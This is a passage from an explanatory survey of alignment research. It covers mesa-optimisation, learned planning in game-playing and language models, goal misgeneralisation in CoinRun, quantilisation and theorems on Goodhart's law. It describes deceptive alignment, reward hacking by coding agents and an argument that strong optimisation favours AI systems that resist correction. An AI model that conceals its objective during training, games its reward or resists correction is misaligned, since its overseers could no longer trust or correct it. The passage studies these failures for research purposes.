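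Unlike early humans, who knew nothing about natural selection, language models learn about their own kind of training from text, so a model can represent its trainers' objective and might adopt it. But a model with a different objective could use the same information to behave well during training so that training doesn't change that objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

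### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) trained networks on the game by reinforcement learning, without giving them a search procedure or a model of the rules. The networks are recurrent, so they carry information from one step to the next. One version solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes. A hand-written tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94%, but took 10 hours.

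The networks do better with more computation before they act. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had a network process the opening position six extra times before its first move, which raised its success rate by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with this extra processing, the network otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

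The network had also learned to gain thinking time on its own. It sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though each step carried a 0.1-point penalty. Giving it six penalty-free thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a probe to read the network's internal activity at one square of the maze. The probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. When they drew these predictions as arrows across the whole maze, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead with a similar probe.

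A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the agent's internal plan changed its behaviour. They built levels where the agent normally took the shorter of two routes. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the long route as the one to take. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size to the activity in random directions.

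| Layer of the network | Agent's route changed | Random control | Box's route changed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple and made for the experiment. On standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected a box in 49.3% of attempts on average. Attempts often failed when they would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end.

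Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the method from the network's weights. The network extends paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can form. If two routes remain, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections behind this suppression, both routes stayed active. This is better evidence of something like search than the 2024 study provided, since that study had concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not compare several plans.

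### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the tree search, so that it chose each move in a single pass. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. Each solution included a first move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up move.

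Before the chess network Leela made its first move, a probe could predict from its internal activity where the follow-up move would land. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then replaced the activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing it at the follow-up move's landing square lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Replacing it at the most influential other square, excluding the first move's landing square and the square where the two positions differed, would on average have reduced that probability only to 37%.

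Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares used by one line often made Leela choose the other. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though they were weak at that distance.

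Leela doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers had found the right move and later layers replaced it. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers increasingly favoured safe play. Reducing this preference restored the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. The network also estimates its chance of winning, and in 97.0% of cases this estimate was higher for the discarded move. Leela's choice of move therefore depends on other learned tendencies as well as planning.

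### Planning in language models

In language models, the best-known evidence comes from rhyming couplets. A 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), that the model represented the rhyming word before reaching it. When the researchers changed this representation, the model ended the line with a different word and adjusted the words leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku the information about the rhyme had moved to the line break before the second line.

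The change to the earlier words matters because predicting a later word from a model's activity is weak evidence of planning. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 will probably write 14 later, and a probe could predict the 14 from the model's activity, but the model only has to add two each time. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) therefore says that a model plans only if it represents a future word and that representation influences what it writes.

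How far ahead a model looks seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) studied models trained on artificial grammars and on path finding. In the grammar task, the models' early computation mostly concerned the next few words. In path finding, it also contained a good deal of information about much later steps.

### From planning to an internal objective

A mesa-optimiser needs an explicit objective as well as a plan. Choosing a rhyme in advance requires only a target for one line, not a goal that guides a model's behaviour in general. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

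The researchers claim that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser. They interpret the strength of activity along a path as the network's estimate of the path's value. The training reward subtracted 0.1 points per step, so a longer path should have a lower value, but the activity did not depend on length. The network usually chose the shorter path only because that path's two ends met sooner. The researchers used this knowledge to make it take the longer of two paths. If their interpretation is right, the network's internal objective differs from its reward, though in a harmless way.

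However, the same activity also stores the plan, so it is debatable whether the network explicitly represents an objective or has simply learned a planning method that tends to earn reward. Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't settle this, and they acknowledged that no general and precise definition of an optimiser existed. The experiments on Sokoban and chess give strong evidence that ordinary training can produce planning, but much weaker evidence for mesa-objectives.

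### CoinRun and the moved coin

An agent can behave as if it had the wrong goal whether or not it contains a search. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and pits to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any.

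Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 game levels with a coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then placed the coin at random in new levels. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

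Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested agents on 50,000 levels with moved coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Trained with the coin always at the end | 59.13% |
| Trained further with the researchers' own method | 71.70% |

The figure in the first row is high because the coin often lies on the agent's path. The trained agent's lead of under four percentage points may only mean that it was better at avoiding obstacles. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The method in the last row constructs two guesses at the reward and asks a person to choose between them. The company that developed this proprietary method also ran the comparison.

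Langosco and colleagues found a simpler remedy. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in about 55% of the changed levels, it misses less than 1% of the total reward, yet this small difference changed what the agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find coins anywhere in the level.

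Variety was less effective in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, where an agent had to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent still went there after the researchers moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner. These agents kept relying on the corner unless the region was quite large.

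The goal that the CoinRun agent learned is hard to identify exactly. To test whether it was heading for the end wall or simply to the right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin made no clear difference to its estimates. The behaviour and the critic suggested different goals, neither of which was the coin. A rule such as "move right and jump over obstacles" could explain the behaviour without any internal search, and the researchers say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

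### How a correct reward can still fail

The CoinRun reward matched what the designers wanted, since it gave points for reaching the coin wherever it was. A different reward might give 10 points for reaching the right-hand end. In the original training levels, both rewards would give points in exactly the same runs. In the policy-gradient formula for the boat, the reward affects the weights only through the return, so both would change the weights identically. Training on those levels therefore could not have taught the agent which reward its designers meant. It learned to move right, which was easier because it doesn't require recognising a coin.

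This distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming, as a comparison with CoastRunners shows:

| | CoastRunners | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| What earned reward | Hitting targets | Collecting the coin |
| Intended goal | Finishing the race quickly | Collecting the coin |
| When the failure appeared | During training | In new levels |
| Score when it failed | Higher than human players' | Low |
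| What would help | A better reward | More varied levels |

The two kinds of failure overlap if the training levels count as part of the specification, because the designers of CoinRun then left the levels that mattered out of it. But the remedies still differ, because no change to how the reward treats the coin could have helped while the coin never moved.

People could see the boat's problem by watching it train, but the CoinRun agent behaves perfectly in every training level. It scores low only when someone tests it with the coin in a different place. Langosco and colleagues argue that such an agent could be more dangerous than one that becomes incompetent in a new setting, because it can still use its abilities to pursue the wrong goal.

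## Quantilisation, a proposal to optimise less

Most of the remedies discussed so far improve the proxy, the tests or the training data. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilisation, which leaves a flawed proxy as it is and limits how hard a system optimises it. Early stopping and the KL penalty do this too, but quantilisation comes with a simple guarantee about harms that nobody has listed.

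### The rule and its guarantee

A quantiliser takes a base distribution, a proxy score and a fraction q. The base distribution gives the probability of each action under some process that people trust, such as a person choosing what to do. The quantiliser ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one of these actions at random in proportion to their base probabilities. For example, if q is 0.1 and the three best actions have base probabilities of 2%, 3% and 5%, it picks them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

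Write p(a) for the base probability of an action and Q(a) for the quantiliser's. The guarantee takes two steps:

1. The quantiliser divides the probability of each action it keeps by q, and drops the rest. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets something in between.) So Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action.
2. Let c(a) be the harm from an action that the proxy leaves out, which is zero or more. The quantiliser's expected harm is the sum of Q(a) × c(a), which by the first step is at most 1/q times the sum of p(a) × c(a). That last sum is the expected harm of the base distribution.

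The designers don't need to know what c is. They only need to believe that the base distribution seldom does much harm.

No other rule with this guarantee gets a higher average score. A rule that raised some action's probability by a factor of more than 1/q would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action. Within this limit, a rule gets the highest average score by multiplying the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions by 1/q, starting from the top, until they add up to 1, as a quantiliser does.

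Suppose one plan in every 1,000 is disastrous, and the disastrous plans score highest. A maximiser always picks one, while a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks one 10% of the time. For the table, suppose also that scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1, and that they are accurate except that they omit the disaster, which lowers a plan's true value by 100.

| q | Average score | Chance of disaster | Average true value |
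|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.1% | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5% | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1% | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10% | −7.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 100% | −96.6 |

A moderate q does better than either extreme. But the best q depends on how common and how severe disasters are, and designers who knew that could probably have included it in the proxy.

### The likeness to best-of-n

Best-of-n has nearly the same guarantee. An output can be selected only if it is among the n draws, so it is at most n times as likely to be selected as it is to appear in a single draw. In the example, best-of-100 picks a disastrous plan 9.5% of the time, about as often as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. Its average score is 2.51, slightly lower than the quantiliser's 2.67.

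The quantiliser samples only from the top 1% of outputs and doesn't favour higher scores within that group. Best-of-100 returns an output from below the top 1% in 37% of cases, and within the top 1% it favours the highest scores. Drawing more candidates, such as 1,000, and picking at random from the best 10 comes closer to a quantiliser, and still raises no output's probability by more than a factor of 100.

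Both methods use only the order of the scores, as *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes for best-of-n. However much the proxy overrates an output, that output can do no better than rank first. Training with a KL penalty depends on the size of the scores, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that when scores have heavy tails, such training can fail severely in a way that best-of-n avoids.

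### Satisficing

Taylor's method is a precise version of satisficing, an older idea from Herbert Simon's critique of rational choice theory. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, describe satisficers as people who search until they find an option that meets their standards, and then choose it.

A satisficing AI is a quantiliser if it draws options at random from the base distribution and takes the first one that scores in the top fraction q. This is rejection sampling, an old technique that *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n. The search takes 1/q draws on average. But a satisficing AI might find its options some other way, in which case the threshold does not determine which acceptable action it will take.

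A satisficer may find it acceptable to become a maximiser. A comment on the essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives an example. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is going on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5, which is below her target. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the 9 and take the 10, which raises her expected total to 9. A satisficer might also build a separate maximiser to do the work, and that maximiser could keep running after the satisficer has met its target.

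Other commenters objected that this depends on how one defines a satisficer. If Sally places no value on a tenth paperclip, she expects 8.5 either way and has no reason to change. That seems right, but such an agent is still maximising a quantity that has a ceiling. It might go to great lengths to make sure it has nine paperclips, for instance by counting them again and again.

MIRI replies that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilise. If one in a million plans in the base distribution involves building a maximiser, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. The reply is weaker if the base distribution comes from software engineers, who set up optimisers as part of their job.

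### Whether the base distribution is safe

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap in which one is rotten. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can be sure that any particular apple is good. The paper then raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

A language model trained to imitate people is an obvious candidate for the base distribution, but it imitates them imperfectly. If one output in 10,000 is something no person would write and the proxy overrates it, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 can return such outputs 1% of the time. Hard tasks are a bigger problem. If only one human plan in a billion would succeed, q has to be about one in a billion, and the guarantee then allows up to a billion times the base distribution's harm. Quantilisation also can't help when every plan in the top fraction scores well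 because of something harmful.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilisation is also weak when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. Suppose actions from the base distribution do, on average, 1,000 units of harm and 1,000 units of good that the proxy doesn't measure. Imitating the base distribution then does no net harm. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 might do up to 100,000 units of harm, without any guarantee that the good would also increase.

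Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action's true value. If the proxy can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If overestimates are limited but underestimates are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, and a quantiliser in between does worse.

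### Many choices in a row

Risk also accumulates as the quantiliser makes more choices. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser in the table has a 1% chance of disaster each time it picks a plan, and a 63% chance over 100 independent picks. Imitation has a 9.5% chance over the same number of picks, so the increase is still less than tenfold. The guarantee holds over repeated choices if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each choice.

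A quantiliser's guarantee, that it makes any harm at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, can fail when choices are quantilised separately and the harm comes from their combination. Suppose a system twice picks a number between 0 and 1, the score is the sum of the two, and the base distribution makes all numbers equally likely. With q = 1/8, a separate quantiliser for each pick always chooses from the top eighth, the numbers above 0.875. The base distribution produces two such numbers only once in 64 tries on average. If harm occurs when both numbers are above 0.875, the quantilisers make it 64 times as likely, which exceeds the guaranteed limit of eight.

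In a more extreme thought experiment, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, with even odds under the base distribution. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Some sequence of trades would encode a dangerous program, even though each trade in it is ordinary and can become at most twice as likely as it was under the base distribution.

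The reply is to quantilise the whole sequence at once. That sequence has a base probability of 1 in 2^1,000,000, so even a tiny q leaves it practically impossible. But the system then has to divide one allowance of selection among all the steps, and with a million steps each gets almost none. In the two-number example, the average total is 1.00 under the base distribution, 1.88 with separate quantilisers and 1.67 with one quantiliser for the pair.

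*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilising agents in reinforcement learning, where an agent always makes its choices in sequence. It leaves open how an agent could set its own threshold as it learns.

### Experiments

Carey ran the main direct test of quantilisation on three games with deliberately flawed proxies. He ranked recordings of human play by proxy score, trained networks to imitate the top fraction, and compared them with networks that imitated all the recordings and with agents trained to maximise the proxy.

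| Game | Proxy | What the maximiser did | Quantilisers compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

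The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three games. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but plain imitation, a simpler method, beat it in two of the three. Video Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied, and quantilisers were expected to do best there. One likely difficulty is that a small q leaves little data to learn from, since 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four.

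Newer experiments test methods related to quantilisation on larger models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The method drew 75 candidate actions and picked one using the score-weighted random choice that Khalaf and colleagues used for language models. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but selection that favoured high scores only very weakly lost most of the gain. No setting was best for both safe completion and the rate of safety violations under every type of scoring error. The paper describes the method as a modest mitigation.

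Other systems satisfice on safety and maximise something else. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) found that about 90% of a model's responses scoring above −12, on a scale from −36 to 0, were harmless, so it requires responses to pass that threshold but doesn't try to raise their scores further. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) applies a similar threshold while a model is still reasoning. It warns that the result depends on the quality of the model that scores safety.

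*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) shows that if a filter wrongly accepts some unsafe answers, maximising a reward among the accepted answers can make the unsafe ones more likely to be chosen. Suppose 1% of the accepted answers are unsafe and these score highest for helpfulness. Best-of-100 then returns an unsafe answer 63% of the time, compared with 10% for a quantiliser with q = 0.1.

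### The cost of optimising less

A developer who limits optimisation gives up performance wherever the proxy is right, and may lose customers to one who doesn't. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, leaves open whether such methods can be competitive, and calls for more experiments on how they trade performance for safety. It adds that nobody has tested most of them in frontier systems, and names one exception, which is training that rewards each step by an overseer's approval instead of by its later results. In one experiment, an agent wrote tests and then code to pass them. The overseer gave no extra reward for tests that were easy to exploit, since they didn't look useful, and the method avoided multi-step reward hacking.

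Optimising less doesn't always reduce performance. In Wahi's example with five outputs, a quantiliser with q = 0.2 returns answers worth 0.79 on average, while best-of-n never averages above 0.68. In such cases, developers have their own reasons to stop optimising early. Taylor designed the method for cases where they have much less reason to, because the harm is rare or falls on other people. She also proposed a variant that limits a system's impact only in a chosen domain, which might give up less of the benefit.

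Sampling is practical when q is 0.01, but a q of one in a billion would need about a billion draws for each decision. A system would instead have to learn to produce actions from that top fraction directly. How to train a quantiliser is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

An alternative is to optimise just as hard, but first correct the proxy on the kinds of outputs that optimisation will favour. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) use expert labels on a limited number of outputs to correct an AI judge, then optimise against the corrected judge. They draw the outputs for labelling from a model already optimised against the old judge, with extra weight on its rarer outputs.

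A toy model by Dandapanthula and colleagues shows why this helps. Suppose 1,000 bad outputs together make up 0.1% of what a model writes, and the judge overrates them all. By their formulas, labelling about 23,000 outputs chosen this way would find every bad output with 99% confidence, while labelling 1.6 million ordinary outputs would still miss some. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, the method reduced reward hacking where labelling ordinary outputs did not. The theory assumes that the judge's ratings are already fairly close to the experts' view, and the researchers acknowledge that developers typically can't verify this.

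## Whether strong optimisation of a flawed measure must end badly

Limiting optimisation has drawbacks, so it matters how often strong optimisation of a flawed measure does harm. The cases so far are mixed. Exact search ruined a translation system's output, while gradient ascent against AlphaFold produced proteins that work. Several researchers have studied the question mathematically, and some of their theorems make harm look like the default, but each rests on assumptions that real training may not meet.

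### Features that the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several features that people value. The proxy measures only some of these features, which all compete for limited resources. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could raise its score by lowering an omitted feature further and using the freed resources to increase a measured one.

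Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of either feature costs twice as much as the last. The proxy counts only happiness. Suppose the system starts with three units of each and gives up beauty only when it needs the resources:

| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
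|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Beauty cut to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Beauty cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Beauty cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Beauty cut to −10, if that is possible | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

The first step helps because there are spare resources. After that, the system gives up increasing amounts of beauty for ever smaller gains in happiness. Giving up the last ten units of beauty adds only 0.07 units of happiness.

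Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises the last row. It applies when any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad. If a feature omitted from the proxy can also fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level.

That proviso matters because, if beauty can't go below zero and the system starts with two units of each feature, full optimisation raises the true value from 4 to 4.25. Neth also objects that the theorem excludes any scale of value with a worst possible state, although proxies can fail on such scales too. He proposes the simpler condition that the present state is better than every possible state in which some omitted feature is at its minimum. When this condition holds, full optimisation of the proxy must end in a loss. Starting with three units of each feature meets the condition,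 but starting with two doesn't.

Both results describe where optimisation ends but not how soon it does harm. They also assume that reducing a feature the proxy leaves out always frees resources that can raise the proxy, which is often false. For example, a program that already passes every visible test cannot score higher by failing on other inputs.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work in their model. A system that holds constant every feature the proxy omits can't do this kind of damage. People can also replace the proxy at regular intervals with one that covers the features they currently care about most. This second remedy works as long as the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Neth replies that people who could measure all these features, and how much each one matters, would hardly need a proxy.

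### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues look for proxies that are safe however a system optimises them. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. It sometimes gives two lists the same score when one is better, but it never scores the worse list higher.

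This changes once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, every day, scores 1 on the two-room proxy and is worth 1. Cleaning the attic on nine days out of ten and the kitchen every day scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

The general reason is the same geometry as in the example of the walker with a faulty compass, where the compass stands for the proxy. If the compass is off by even one degree, some nearly sideways step goes slightly in the direction it points but also away from the goal. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all such small steps are available, an unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Restricting the choice to policies that score near the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because small steps are still available among them. But for a finite list of policies, there is always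 an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

The definition is strict because it treats a one-degree error the same as an 80-degree error. It also counts harmless cases as hackable, such as a dishwashing robot that could score badly at washing dishes and solve climate change instead. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", since the theorem doesn't cover which policies training is likely to reach. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the proxies would have been hackable by this definition, but true reward rose and then fell in only about a fifth of cases.

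### Where the errors lie

Wahi's earlier examples showed that a constant error does no harm, and that the distance a policy has moved doesn't show how much it exploits the proxy's errors. The harm depends on which candidates the proxy overrates.

Errors in scoring common outputs can make even weak optimisation harmful. In a second version of his five-output example, Wahi gives the highest score to the most common output, which is worthless. A single draw is worth 0.31 on average, but drawing two outputs and keeping the higher-scoring one lowers the average to 0.18. No amount of selection on this score is safe, so the only remedy is a better score.

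If the errors have a limited range, KL divergence does limit the damage. Let M be the difference between the proxy's largest and smallest error. Wahi shows that after a shift of d nats, the proxy's average overestimate can have grown by at most

M × √(d/2)

With M = 1, a shift of 0.08 nats can add at most 0.2. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. Best-of-16 sampling can shift a policy by 1.8 nats, so the guarantee is useful only for very mild optimisation.

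Wang, Tian and colleagues propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, a broader account of why exploitable errors are so common in language models. People care about many qualities of an answer, but an evaluator compresses them into one score, so very different answers can score the same. For example, a valid proof and an invented one may both earn full marks. Optimisation then amplifies whichever kind of answer is easier to produce. Developers also revise the evaluator as the model changes, and the two can adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots.

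The hypothesis explains how a proxy can fail even if it never ranks a bad answer above a good one. If the two tie, training doesn't favour the good one, as with the four leap-year functions that passed the same tests. However, compression alone doesn't make harm inevitable, because a single number can be enough to rank answers correctly for a particular task. The hypothesis also doesn't predict how often this mechanism will cause harm.

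### How large the errors can get

The size of the rarest errors also matters. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than exponentially as x grows. Normal distributions have light tails, while share returns have heavy ones.

With light tails, a measure can seem to break down even though selecting by it still works. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this the benign form of the law. In the optimiser's curse example, the errors are normally distributed with the same spread as the true values. The correlation between score and value is 0.71 among all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1%, whose scores are so close together that their order depends largely on the errors. Yet the top 1% are worth 1.9 on average, against 0 for all candidates.

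Rare but enormous errors have a different effect. Suppose true values again have mean 0 and spread 1, and the score is exact except that one candidate in 1,000 gets a random bonus. The bonuses are so large and varied that the candidate with the biggest one always scores highest, whatever its true value.

| Candidates compared | Chance that none has a bonus | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
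| 10 | 99% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.0 |

The benefit of selection disappears, but the winner is no worse than a candidate picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call it the weak form of the law when over-optimising is useless for the true goal, and the strong form when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which one occurs. If errors are independent of value, the results are:

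| Tail of true value | Tail of error | Effect of extreme selection |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | Benign form |
| Heavy | Light | No Goodhart effect |
| Light | Heavy | Weak form |
| Heavy | Heavy | Depends on which tail is heavier |

The usual protection in language-model training, a penalty on KL divergence, can fail when errors have heavy tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying as close as one likes to the starting model. Suppose an ordinary output's reward exceeds x with a probability of 1/x², for any x above 1. The policy behaves as before, except that it produces outputs above some threshold more often:

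| Reward threshold | Usual frequency | New frequency | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |

The second policy gains the same extra reward with about one five-hundredth of the divergence. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.00015 nats could raise the average by only 0.02. The policy behaves like the starting model 99.999% of the time, so its outputs are hardly any better despite the extra reward. This work uses "catastrophic" to mean only that optimisation achieves nothing.

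The theorem implies that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models and found mostly light tails. An attack on one of them found token sequences with somewhat higher rewards, but these were very improbable. Using the best one 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger attack might find larger errors.

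Capping the reward prevents the problem with heavy tails, but the cap can introduce its own flaw. A trading program with capped rewards would be penalised equally for a large loss and a ruinous one. Failure can also occur without heavy tails. Coding agents usually get a reward of 0 or 1, and they still learn to cheat.

If reward models have light tails, something else must explain why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there depend on a candidate's true value. In their example, the score is exact for candidates worth more than 1 or less than −1, and has an error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. Only one candidate in a billion is worth 6 or more, but a candidate worth 0 needs an error of three standard deviations to score 6, which happens about one time in 740. The highest scores therefore go mostly to mediocre candidates,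 even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of value. Kwa and colleagues state that the winner's value approaches 0 under extreme selection. Under their assumptions it should approach 1, because the better of the mediocre candidates need smaller errors to reach a high score, but in either case it stops growing.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* lists light-tailed errors as benign even without independence, but this example shows that this can't hold for every kind of dependence. With heavy-tailed errors, the paper finds that dependence can turn the weak form into the strong one. Developers can't use any of these results to predict which form to expect, because they would need to know the errors on outputs nobody has seen yet.

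### The argument for a limit on optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a trained model never fully satisfies its objective. The network may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best weights. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. Maier and colleagues consider it plausible that strong optimisation turns these gaps into harm by default, and point out that nobody can know beforehand at what point this will happen.

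They add that a general-purpose system can achieve most objectives better if it stays in operation and gains abilities. Strong optimisation would therefore favour systems that resist correction, and people might permanently lose control. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation before that happens.

The argument is weak where it claims that harm is the default. Not knowing how a proxy's errors are distributed isn't evidence that they are harmful. Some gaps between a proxy and the goal can even help, as beam search's errors did in machine translation. The point at which optimisation starts to do harm can also sometimes be predicted. Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n sampling held far beyond the data they had fitted it to, though they needed a second model in place of the true measure.

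The case for caution is stronger when a failure would be irreversible, because developers then can't use trial and error to find out how much optimisation is too much. But if they don't know that, they also can't be sure that a given limit is low enough. The limit would need some other justification, such as a quantiliser's guarantee.

### From a flawed objective to catastrophe

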